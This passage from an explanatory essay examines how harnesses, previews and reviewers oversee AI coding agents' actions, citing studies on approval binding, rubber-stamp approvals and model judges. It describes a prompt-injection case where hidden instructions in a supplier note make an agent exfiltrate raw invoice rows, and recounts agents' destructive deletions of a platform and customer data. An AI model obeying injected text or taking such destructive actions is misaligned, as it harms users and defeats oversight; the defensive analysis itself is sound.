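Adding a tool to the list removes prompts for its ordinary uses but may let some misuses through. Removing one does the opposite. An empty list would eliminate silent passes, but the mediator would request approval for practically everything. Weng concludes that a mediator that only analyses commands as they arrive can adjust this trade-off but can't avoid it. He suggests that analysing what programs do as they run might help.

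Better analysis can still reduce misses. When Weng taught the prototype to recognise more kinds of risky writes and reads, silent passes fell from 15.0 to 10.0 percent. He measured the improvement on the same catalogue, so the prototype may do somewhat worse on abuses outside it.

A list of trusted tools is also riskier than a bank's list of trusted payees. Someone on the bank's list can only receive money, but a single command-line tool may be able to read files, delete them and send them elsewhere. Trusting only particular uses of a tool, such as displaying a project's status, would be safer, but someone would have to maintain a longer list.

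Weng also tested the prototype on 22 attack cases. It explained 17 and labelled the other 5 as uninspectable or otherwise risky. It also refused all three attempts to substitute a different action after approval. These results are weaker evidence because he wrote both the cases and the analyser. An earlier version also had a perfect score on its own test cases but missed common abuses.

He didn't test the prototype with live commercial agents or with people, so it is unknown whether reviewers would understand the displays or how they would respond after seeing the same warning on many harmless commands.

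### Binding an approval to a state

A hash check can't detect a change in the state. If the customer deletion waits overnight for approval and a colleague imports 300 old accounts in the meantime, the statement and its hash stay the same, but the statement now deletes 1,484 customers instead of 1,184. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists other reasons an earlier approval can become unsuitable, including expired evidence, a new policy version and an approval that covers an earlier form of the action.

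#### A saved Terraform plan

Terraform has a built-in way to connect an approval to a state. A user can save a plan to a file, review it and then apply that file:

```
terraform plan -out=change.tfplan
terraform apply change.tfplan
```

The second command carries out the saved plan without computing a new one. If the user runs `terraform apply` without the file name, Terraform makes a new plan, which may differ from the one the reviewer read. The saved plan also identifies the version of the state file (Terraform's record of existing resources) it was based on. If another run has since changed that record, Terraform rejects the plan as stale.

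This would have helped Grigorev only if the deletion plan had been saved before the agent replaced the state file, because Terraform would then have rejected it. Terraform would have carried out a plan saved afterwards, including the deletion of the course platform. Binding ensures that the reviewer gets what they approved, so it makes careful reading more important.

The check also depends on the state file, not the cloud. If a colleague changes a server by hand through the cloud provider's website, the state file stays the same and Terraform doesn't treat the plan as stale. Values listed as "(known after apply)" are also still unknown at review. Finally, someone must protect the saved file. If an agent can replace `change.tfplan` after the review, the approval no longer applies to a particular plan, unless the harness has saved a hash of the file and checks it.

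#### Rechecking a precondition

For most other actions, a developer has to write such a check. *Authorization you build*, UT Austin teaching material on agents, describes a program that publishes a makeup quiz. Before asking for approval, the program prepares a complete request with the course, quiz, student, opening and closing times, and a hash of the questions. It also lists the preconditions that the student hasn't attempted the quiz and that nobody has published it yet.

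The approval contains a hash of this request, the identity of the approver, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a random number that works only once. Just before publishing, the program checks everything again. Its rule has four parts:

run only if H(a′) = H(a), C(s′) is true, t < e, and n is unused

Here *a* is the approved action, *a′* is the action about to run, *H* is the hash, *C* is the list of preconditions, *s′* is the current state, *t* is the current time, *e* is the expiry time and *n* is the random number.

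For the customer deletion, the preconditions could be that the statement deletes 1,184 customers and 9,730 orders. The harness would recount both before running the statement. After the import, it would find 1,484 customers and stop.

Counts can miss changes, though. Suppose one inactive customer logs in overnight, which takes them out of the deletion, and a colleague imports one old account, which adds another. The statement would still delete 1,184 customers, but not the same ones. A hash of the sorted customer numbers would reveal the difference. The harness should hash the sorted order numbers too.

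The data may also change in the short gap between the last check and the action. If the harness recounts the rows and then starts the deletion as a separate step, an import could finish in between. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) requires that no relevant change can occur between the final check and the start of the action. For a single database, a harness can meet this requirement by locking the tables and running the check and the deletion in one transaction, though this makes other users wait.

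#### Checking the result before keeping it

Databases also let a system check the effect itself. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed EffectMatch, which starts with a list of approved changes. It runs the action inside a transaction, records the changes and compares them with the list. It keeps the changes only if they match exactly and otherwise rolls them back.

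In the main EffectMatch example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database has a trigger that also adds a notification. The agent's statement exactly matches the approved one, and the database reports success, but EffectMatch detects the extra notification and cancels both changes. If someone blocks the vendor between the approval and the payment, EffectMatch rejects the action before running it, because the approval applied to an earlier state.

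Zhang and colleagues tested this on three database tasks by making the database add a row, omit one or alter a value. They ran each fault three times per task, for 27 runs in total. A rule that checked only the submitted statement accepted all 27, while EffectMatch rejected them all. EffectMatch also completed all nine runs that had no fault. On 12 business tasks, it rejected 117 incorrect results. A comparison system that cancelled only when a tool reported an error accepted all of them.

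The researchers listed the approved changes in advance, working from the task, the starting data and the business rules. An ordinary reviewer won't have such a list, but a harness could use the preview computed from a trial run instead. The reviewer would approve the deletion of particular customers and orders, and the harness would keep the result only if the real run deleted exactly those rows.

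EffectMatch can do this only for changes it can observe. Before it runs an action, it must establish that it can either observe or block every route to a lasting change, and it stops if it finds a route it can't classify. When an outside service can't hold a change for inspection, EffectMatch can check what happened only afterwards, and it can't take back an email or a payment. If it finds a mismatch or can't determine the result, it stops later steps from relying on that result.

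#### What should void an approval

A harness has to detect the changes that matter without asking again after every change that doesn't. The following would matter for the examples above:

| What changes after approval | Example | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The action | A different cutoff date | Hash of the statement |
| Something the action reads | An edited `deploy.py` | Hash of the file |
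| The state that the preview described | 300 imported accounts | New count or hash of the affected rows |
| A rule or someone's authority | The company blocks a vendor | Lookup of the current rules |
| The time | The approval is a day old | Expiry time |
| The number of uses | A program repeats a payment after losing the reply | One-use number |

Bhadane and colleagues use an insurance claim to show why authority belongs on the list. An agent authorized to approve payouts below $5,000 approves one of $4,800. A revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior employee's approval. The original approval was valid, but the agent no longer has the authority to approve the claim.

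Their system saves every fact and rule that an approval depended on. If one of them changes, the approval becomes permanently invalid, even if the change is later reversed. This is strict but sensible, since a figure that rises from $4,800 to $7,200 and then falls back should be reviewed again. Changes to other facts don't affect the approval.

They tested the design on 42 cases that they wrote themselves. It detected all 15 approvals that later became invalid and stopped 14 of the actions in time. The last had already started and needed a correction afterwards. The comparison system detected none, but they had designed it not to check again, so the test is weak evidence of how the design compares with serious alternatives. The more useful result is the added burden on people, who were sent 14 of 43 actions instead of 5. The four researchers report no results from live use, and two of them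 have email addresses at what appears to be a vendor of such controls.

A simpler system would save a hash of the entire state and void the approval after any change. In five cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, this approach made 74 new decisions and voided five approvals unnecessarily, while the selective approach did neither. In the customer database, a hash of every order would become outdated whenever an active customer bought something, so a reviewer might never approve the deletion in time.

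Saving only selected facts risks missing a relevant change. For example, if the harness saves only the number of customers, a new rule that deletes their support tickets won't void the approval, because the number stays the same. Bhadane and colleagues recommend saving more facts or asking a person when it is unclear what an action depends on.

Once an approval is void, the harness needs a new one. UT Austin recommends returning the reason for stopping, the current state and a newly prepared request. For the customer deletion, the new prompt could begin with "1,484 customers, up from 1,184 when you approved this". If the reviewer is unavailable, the deletion should wait.

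## What people do with previews and descriptions

A harness can guarantee that an approval covers exactly what appeared on the screen, but not that the reviewer read and understood it. Some reviewers don't read the prompt. Others read it without understanding it, or understand it but rely on a part that doesn't justify approval, such as the model's claim that a table is unused. These failures need different remedies, and a computed preview helps with some more than others.

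### Approving without reading

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including reading sensitive files, changing production settings and running destructive commands. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type this way. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 percent among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

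Wu and colleagues conclude that code review and action approval are separate checks, and that developers who are careful in one aren't necessarily careful in the other. Developers review code after it is written and can return to it later, but an approval prompt interrupts their other work to get a decision on an action that hasn't happened yet.

The figures are self-reported, and approving without close review isn't always a mistake, for example when an agent asks for the tenth time to run the same tests. But knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used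 agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more requests.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one answer:

| How they handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
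| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

In the same survey, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with the 47.7 percent who read requests carefully, so neither figure is a reliable measure of what people do. The share who focus on the command or title matters for design, because in some products a model probably writes the title. A reviewer who reads only the title then sees the model's description but misses the computed preview, even if it is just below.

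Attention also declines with repetition. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring after many similar requests, and another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Salerno and colleagues connect this to older research on security warnings, which people notice less the more often they see them.

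They also report that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would do the same if only seven of every 100 requests were harmful, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But close reading rarely changes the answer, and people tend to stop doing things that rarely make a difference. Weng's prototype put the same "uninspectable" label on 87 percent of ordinary commands, which could easily encourage people to stop reading closely.

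Longer prompts are unlikely to help. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1 percent of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped reviewing the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

A computed preview can give someone who is skimming a reason to stop, though it can't make anyone read it. Most respondents (76.6 percent) said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they were more careful with unexpected requests. With "Deletes 9,730 orders" at the top of the prompt, the employee who wanted a lower fee would see a deletion they didn't expect. The description "Remove inactive customer accounts" would match what they expected, so it would give them less reason to stop.

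Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, and suggest that diffs encourage closer reading by giving people something concrete to check. But two of the four types were reading sensitive files and accessing private data, which don't produce a diff. It seems at least as likely that careful people both inspect diffs and read prompts.

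### Reading without understanding

The best argument for model-written descriptions is that many people can't read the alternative. king, the Cursor user who complained about the allowlist message, wanted one plain sentence for each command so that nobody would have to parse it. For example, king suggested "Migrating database tables into MySQL" for `php artisan migrate`, which applies pending changes to a database's structure. Someone who hasn't used that software wouldn't understand the command, but could at least learn from the sentence that it involves a database.

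Diffs can be hard to read too, even for professionals. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 55 percent of developers had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes to many files, and 51 percent had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A car rental owner who uses an agent to manage bookings would probably find a 400-line diff even harder to read.

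*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier studies in which explanations helped people with limited programming skills understand and fix model-written code, especially when the explanations clarified jargon and showed what happened as the code ran. It also cites work on spreadsheets in which splitting generated code into helper and summary columns made problems easier to diagnose. The paper suggests that formats other than natural language may support more reliable judgments. A helper column shows intermediate values, so people can notice a wrong total without reading the formula.

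Making an agent's work easier to inspect doesn't guarantee better results. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used an ordinary spreadsheet agent and one called Pista, which offered explanations and ways to examine its calculations. They found an average of 2.12 issues per session with Pista and 1.75 with the ordinary agent, but their success rates were almost the same, at 53 and 50 percent.

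People may also overestimate how much they understand. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0 percent believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves aloud, described their understanding as partial or nonexistent. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something they didn't expect.

A computed preview can solve this problem if its designer writes it for its readers. A reader can understand "Deletes 1,184 customers and 9,730 orders" without knowing SQL, whereas a PostgreSQL plan with `rows=0` on its first line takes more expertise to read than the statement it describes. Plain wording doesn't always require a model, because for a common action such as deleting rows, a developer can write the sentence once and have software fill in the numbers.

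Models are more useful for the many actions that no developer has described, and for relating an action to what someone asked for. But king's example also shows the risk, because the changes that `php artisan migrate` applies are in other files, and "Migrating database tables into MySQL" would fit either a change that adds a column or one that deletes a table.

### Trusting the wrong part

A clear explanation can make people more willing to accept a claim, even if it is false. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people judged a model's answers to questions, some with explanations and some without. The explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People also felt more confident and were less likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed an error.

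*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with code. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets some condition. Each of 86 Python programmers saw ten short functions, each with a model-written assertion, and decided whether the assertion was correct. Sometimes a plain-language comment explained the assertion. The comment either matched the assertion exactly, was too strict, left out a condition, or was both too strict and missing a condition.

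One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1], but the incorrect assertion required [1, 1] and so rejected the right result. A programmer could find the error by working through an example like this one, but probably not by reading the assertion quickly.

The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was similar for both, at around 4 out of 5. Comments made no overall difference to accuracy. However, poor comments reduced the odds of a correct judgment by 42 percent compared with accurate comments, and raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment.

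Approving a command is a different task from judging code, and the assertions and comments came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Newer models may write fewer bad comments. But the result is mainly about the readers, who had advantages over most reviewers: they were programmers, they had the code in front of them, and judging it was their only task. Claude Code's approval prompt has much the same layout, with a command and a short explanation of it. So showing the command beside the description may not protect a reviewer from a bad description.

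*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) shows how this kind of trust develops in ordinary work. It draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the company where the researchers worked. One developer described glancing over the agent's reasoning, its work and its closing summary, and concluding that "it did the right thing based on what it said". A check like this can catch an agent that did something other than what it announced, but not a mistaken belief that shaped both the work and the summary, such as the one behind Grigorev's deletion.

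Other developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, although both could be missing the same information. Another said that when the code used an unfamiliar library, he usually had to trust the model. This is a problem for the readability argument, because the people who most need a description are also the least able to tell when it is wrong. The interviews can't show how common these habits are, and they mostly concern reviewing finished work. But a reviewer with only a few seconds to approve a command has even more reason to rely on them.

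People can also come to trust an agent less without understanding its work any better. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 developers, half of whom used a coding agent through chat alone while the other half also had a diagram of the project. The diagram group trusted the agent less, but the two groups scored similarly on the main test of how well they understood the project. The groups were very small, and the study didn't test computed previews, because a model drew the diagram.

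Computed previews can help most against misplaced trust, because they give the reviewer a fact that doesn't come from the model. If the model's description refers to a test database but a lookup returns "production", the reviewer has a reason to refuse the action.

Reviewers can also trust a preview too much. `DELETE 1184` gives an exact count from the database, but a reviewer who doesn't know that the count excludes orders may be more confident than they would be without the preview.

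### Accurate descriptions, unwanted actions

People can also approve actions outside their request even when the description is accurate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Their instructions required 11 of these. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

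Every participant saw the same plain-language descriptions, which included the data, recipient or amount involved. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. People in a third group first set their own rules for four categories of action, choosing to allow them, never allow them or be asked each time.

| Group | People | Overreach actions approved when asked |
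|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 34 | 40.3% |
| A model filtered the actions first | 44 | 46.1% |
| Set their own rules first | 35 | 66.8% |

The third figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because people in that group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask". Some of them also joined later, when Yan was no longer assigning people to groups at random. All three groups felt they had a high level of control.

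Participants who decided on all 18 actions took an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. Their approval rates varied widely by action. Only 20.6 percent let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, while 88.2 percent let it call the airport to confirm a flight.

It is hard to say how many of these approvals were errors, because someone may like the idea of a lounge pass, especially when the money isn't real. But some people in the third group contradicted themselves, approving 24 of the 56 requested overreach actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

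A preview of the effects would have added little here, since the prompt already gave the price of the lounge pass and described the deletion as permanent. But it included no reminder that nobody had asked for the purchase or the deletion. Yan also kept the wording constant, so the experiment can't show whether different descriptions would have led to different decisions.

### An experiment with four approval screens

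*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied what reviewers saw. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by comparing the file's contents with the user's original instruction.

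Eighty unpaid volunteers were divided into four groups of 20, each with a different approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
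| With the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The statement on the last screen resembled a computed preview because it was designed to use recorded events rather than the agent's account. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. This was not labeled a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the statement with the instruction.

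Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The consequence statement may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

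The better screens also took longer. At the median times, 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence statement. Participants made only 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, after two practice ones, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone would decide after already approving 90 harmless requests that day.

It also didn't compare computed previews with model-written descriptions. Each of the first three screens added information to the one before, and no group was shown a false description. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) tested explanations of code changes with 34 people, but all of them could see the diff, including those who got no explanation. No published experiment appears to have compared diffs with descriptions for approving an agent's actions. Wu and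 colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether previews of effects improve decisions or only increase confidence.

A direct test would give reviewers the same actions with a computed preview, a description or both. Some descriptions would be wrong and some previews incomplete, such as a count that leaves out the orders. The researchers would record whether each reviewer opened the full preview before deciding, then ask what the action would change. This would help distinguish reviewers who hadn't read the prompt, those who had misunderstood it, and those who understood the effect and approved it anyway. Harmful requests should be rare and arrive while reviewers are busy with something else, as they would at work.

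## Descriptions checked against computed results

Many reviewers need a plain description of an agent's action, but a model can write one that is wrong in ways they can't detect. A harness can reduce this risk by taking the facts in the description from software, or by comparing the model's description with what software computed.

### Templates filled with decoded values

A template is a sentence with gaps that software fills from the action. Cryptocurrency wallets use a well-developed version. On Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs called contracts, a transaction reaches the wallet as data meant for machines. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* gives the example amount 1000000000000000000. To display this as "1 UNI", the wallet needs to have two facts: which token the number refers to and how many decimal places that token has.

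Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, a draft standard, put this missing information in a file called a descriptor. For a transfer of tokens, the descriptor contains the template "Send {value} to {to}", which a wallet fills as follows:

1. It checks that the transaction's blockchain and contract address match those in the descriptor.
2. It identifies the function that the transaction calls and finds the template for it.
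3. It decodes the values and formats each one, for example as a token amount or a name.
4. It puts the formatted values into the template.

The owner then reads "Send 100 USDT to cyberdrk.eth". A person wrote the words around the values, but this is still a computed preview because the sentence changes whenever the amount or recipient does. This kind of preview can also show permissions to withdraw tokens later, which simulated balances can miss. For these permissions, the descriptor can set a threshold above which the wallet displays any amount as "Unlimited".

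Castillo and colleagues expect app developers to write the descriptors because developers know how people will use each function. But developers have an interest in making their transactions look harmless. A descriptor can mark a value as never visible, so a wallet could display a true sentence that leaves out something the owner needs to know.

Wallets therefore need a reason to trust a descriptor. In *Clear Signing*, the Ethereum Foundation's launch announcement, Bruikman (2026) says that anyone can contribute a descriptor, independent reviewers attest to its accuracy, and each wallet decides which sources to trust. Sourcify warns that being listed in the public registry doesn't make a descriptor safe.

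If a function has no template, the standard recommends a fallback such as "Unknown function" with the raw values, and forbids the wallet from using an unrelated template. If the wallet can't fill a gap in the template, it must drop the whole sentence, show a fixed word such as "Send" and list the values separately. Participants in the standard's discussion thread, *EIP-7730*, disagreed about descriptors that reviewers no longer vouch for. One said the wallet would refuse to show the plain-language version. Another wanted a separate status, "removed - malicious", because a withdrawn descriptor, unlike most missing ones, may be a sign of danger.

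The values inserted into a template can also mislead, even when the template itself is accurate. Castillo and colleagues describe a token whose name contains the words "to vitalik.eth". A wallet could display "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth to 0x123…", with the real recipient at the end. A harness that inserts file names or customer names into sentences has the same problem, so it should mark where each value begins and ends.

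Some evidence suggests that decoded requests help people. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) tested a prototype that turns wallet requests into plain-language explanations with risk cues. Among 128 participants, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately and with less mental effort than those who used an ordinary wallet interface. The prototype doesn't implement ERC-7730, and the risk cues may account for part of the improvement. Understanding a risk doesn't always lead people to refuse it. In an earlier study with 30 people, participants rated a request for unlimited spending as the riskiest of eight, but 40 percent would still have signed it.

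Sourcify estimates that the format can handle perhaps 99 percent of cases. Agents are harder to cover because a shell command can start any program, while a contract has a fixed set of functions. Templates should work best for tools with a few well-defined operations, such as cancelling an order.

### Grounded summaries

A grounded summary is a text that a model composes from a computed preview and that a reader can check against it. For example, the harness can number the lines of a diff or plan and require the model to link each claim to the line that supports it. For the customer deletion, the numbered preview might look like this:

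```
1  customers deleted:    1,184
2  customers kept:      38,816
3  orders deleted:       9,730
4  orders kept:        476,570
```

A model could summarise it as "This removes 1,184 customers [1] and keeps the other 38,816 [2]. The company will still have 476,570 orders [4]." Every claim is true and every link leads to the right line, but the summary doesn't mention that the company would lose orders, and its last sentence suggests that the orders are safe.

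A model can mislead without intending to, since its description has to leave out most of a long preview. Suppose 399 lines of a 400-line diff rename a variable and the other line cuts backup retention from 365 days to 30. "Renames a variable throughout the project" describes almost the whole diff accurately but omits the one change that could destroy data.

The harness could take over part of the selection by requiring every deletion, payment, outgoing message and change of permissions to appear in at least one claim, and by adding any missing line to the summary. Software can enforce this rule by comparing line numbers. It is harder to check whether a sentence follows from the line it cites. "Removes 1,184 inactive customers [1]" has a valid link, but nothing in line 1 shows that the customers are inactive.

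Numbers are easier to protect because the model can write a placeholder such as `{line 3}` and the harness can fill in the number, as a wallet fills in a template.

Unlike a fixed template, a grounded summary is also vulnerable to instructions that other people put in the text the model reads. For example, a file in the diff could contain an instruction to describe the change as "formatting only".

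### Declaring the effect in advance

In a consistency check, the agent declares what its action will change before software computes the effect. The harness then compares the declaration with the computed effect and stops if they differ. EffectMatch makes a similar comparison, but it uses a list of changes that someone has already approved rather than one supplied by the agent.

For the customer deletion, the agent might declare, in a form that software can test, its false belief that the statement deletes fewer than 2,000 customers and nothing else. A trial run would show that the statement also deletes orders, and the harness would stop.

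The check is much weaker if the agent sees the computed effect first, because it can copy the result. A declaration of 1,184 customers and 9,730 orders would match even though nobody had wanted to delete any orders. After a mismatch, the harness should therefore show the reviewer the original declaration next to the computed effect, instead of letting the agent revise its declaration until it matches.

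#### Quoted text in file edits

Some file edits already include a small declaration of this kind. An agent can identify the text it wants to replace by quoting it or by giving line numbers. If the file has changed since the agent read it, the software may not find the quoted text and can refuse the edit, whereas with line numbers it replaces whatever is now on those lines.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured the difference with 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi defined the correct result of each edit before any software applied it, then changed the files in ways they might change after an agent had read them, such as by adding lines or changing the indentation. Each trial could end in success, a clean failure that the agent would know about, or a silent failure, where the software changed the wrong text without reporting an error.

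| How the edit identifies its target | Correct after the file changed | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which quotes the surrounding lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Approximate matching looks like a good compromise for single-part edits, but its silent failures rose to 39.3 percent when an edit had several parts. Exact quotations can also fail if the same text appears twice. When the software accepted the first match, 2.0 percent of those edits silently changed the wrong place.

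Althoubi's remedy, Robust-Apply, refuses an edit if the quotation is too short or matches more than one place. If there is no exact match, it accepts an approximate one only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and at least 0.20 higher than that of the next best match. It produced one silent failure in 8,320 trials. Because it refuses more edits, it completed about 51 percent of single edits to changed files, compared with 98 percent for ordinary approximate matching.

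#### Checking commands without a model

Althoubi built a deterministic verifier for shell commands. It always returns the same result for the same command and environment. Before a command runs, the verifier checks the syntax with the shell's own parser, looks for the program on the computer, and compares the command's options with those in the program's help text.

Althoubi tested the software on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Four fifths of the commands were deliberately broken. The software caught 95.8 percent of the broken commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the broken commands with no false alarms. All the false alarms involved real options that the software had failed to extract from the help text.

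Althoubi reduced the false alarms to 7.0 percent by having the verifier ignore one ambiguous type of option. This didn't reduce detection, but it couldn't have, because the test contained no errors involving that type of option. Real agents may make such errors.

False alarms would also make up a larger share of the warnings in ordinary use. If 1 in 100 of an agent's commands were broken, the improved verifier would flag about 10 broken commands and 69 valid ones in every 1,000. Althoubi sensibly proposes blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and warning about doubtful options. The only real model output in the study was 42 commands and 9 edits, all valid, so the study could not measure how many of an agent's own mistakes the verifier would catch.

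In the tests, Althoubi knew the intended result of each action. In use, the verifier has only the command and the local environment, and Althoubi states that the verifier doesn't judge whether the intended change is right. It would probably pass `terraform destroy`, as well as the `find` command that deletes recent exports instead of old ones, since every option in that `find` command exists.

EffectMatch can catch a silent failure because it needs no error message. Althoubi says rollback can't catch such failures because it starts only after an error, which is true of ordinary rollback.

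### Adding a model as judge

Fixed rules can't settle every case, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, send the doubtful ones to a language model. CARE checks one shell command at a time. It first rewrites disguised commands in a standard form and then calculates a risk score from four ratings between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × command type + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × known patterns + 0.1 × structure

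CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. Scores in between produce a warning. CARE also blocks some of the commands in this middle range, such as those that write to a protected path, and the judge decides the rest. The judge is instructed to block a command when it is uncertain.

In one example, an `rsync` command copies a newly built program to another computer. It scores 0.40 for its type and 0.75 for matching a known pattern of transfers between computers, giving a total of 0.345. The judge recognised the task as routine and allowed it.

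Without the judge, CARE blocks every command that produces a warning. The judge can therefore remove blocks, but it can't catch a dangerous command that the rules have allowed. On a test of 549 commands, CARE caught 75.9 percent of the dangerous ones with or without the judge. Of the 23 commands sent to the judge, it allowed three, all harmless uses of `rsync`. This halved the false alarm rate from 1.82 to 0.91 percent, but three cases are too few to rule out chance. On 300 ordinary tasks, the judge reduced the number of blocked commands from seven to one.

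The judge did harm on another test. Liu and colleagues used a model to write 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and counted how many both passed the check and ran successfully in a closed test environment:

| Protection | Attack commands that ran successfully |
|---|---|
| None | 74.83% |
| CARE's rules alone | 37.33% |
| CARE's rules and the judge | 52.50% |

The judge allowed 91 successful attack commands that the rules alone would have stopped. Qwen3-Coder-30B had both written the commands and judged them. Liu and colleagues consider it plausible that this caused the errors, but they didn't test a judge from another model family.

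A model from another company isn't necessarily safer. Without CARE's rules, Meta's Llama Guard 3 let 70.00 percent of the attack commands run successfully. IBM's Granite Guardian let through only 26.33 percent, but it also blocked 45.9 percent of the safe commands in the main test.

### A second model as the describer

CARE's judge only decides whether to allow a command, but a second model could also write the description. Which errors it shares with the first model depends largely on what it reads:

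| Cause of the first model's error | Second model reads only the command | Second model reads the whole session | Second model reads the computed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip, such as the wrong sign in `find` | Can notice what the command really does | May overlook it because the plan sounds right | Can see which files would disappear |
| A false belief from the session | Doesn't inherit the belief, but can't correct it | Likely to inherit it | Can correct it if the preview covers the fact |
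| A fact that nobody looked up | Lacks it too | Lacks it too | Has it if the preview covers it |
| A weakness from training | May share it, especially if it is the same model | May share it | May still leave out the same kind of effect |

Agreement between two models is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

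Suppose each model is wrong in 5 of 100 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 of 400 cases. If the second model repeated 80% of the first model's errors, both would be wrong in 4 of 100 cases, so the second description would add little protection.

A sensible arrangement would be to give a model from a different company the computed effect and the user's request, but not the first model's explanation. The second model could still omit an important effect from its description, so a harness would need to check that description too.

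### A procedure for checking claims

A harness can check a description from either model in four steps:

1. Compute an effect record, which lists the changes that software found and the places it didn't check. For files, NaSh's effect summary has suitable contents.
2. Split the description into separate claims.
3. Compare each claim with the record and mark it supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
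4. List the effects that no claim mentions.

For the customer deletion, the record comes from the rolled-back trial that counted both tables. The description is "Remove inactive customer accounts".

| Claim or effect | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The action removes customer accounts | Supported | The trial deleted 1,184 customers |
| The accounts are inactive | Unverifiable | The record has no definition of "inactive" |
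| The action deletes 9,730 orders | Omitted | No claim mentions orders |

The company could make the unverifiable claim testable by defining an inactive account as one with no login since the start of 2024. All 1,184 customers would then fit the definition. Software could also search the remaining accounts and would find that the 312 that have never logged in fit it too. If the agent had written "Remove all inactive customer accounts", the harness would mark the word "all" as contradicted.

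With that definition, the approval prompt might look like this:

```
Deletes 1,184 customers (last login before 1 January 2024)
Deletes 9,730 orders - NOT IN THE AGENT'S DESCRIPTION
Keeps 312 inactive customers who have never logged in
Not checked: emails, outside services

Agent's description: "Remove inactive customer accounts"
```

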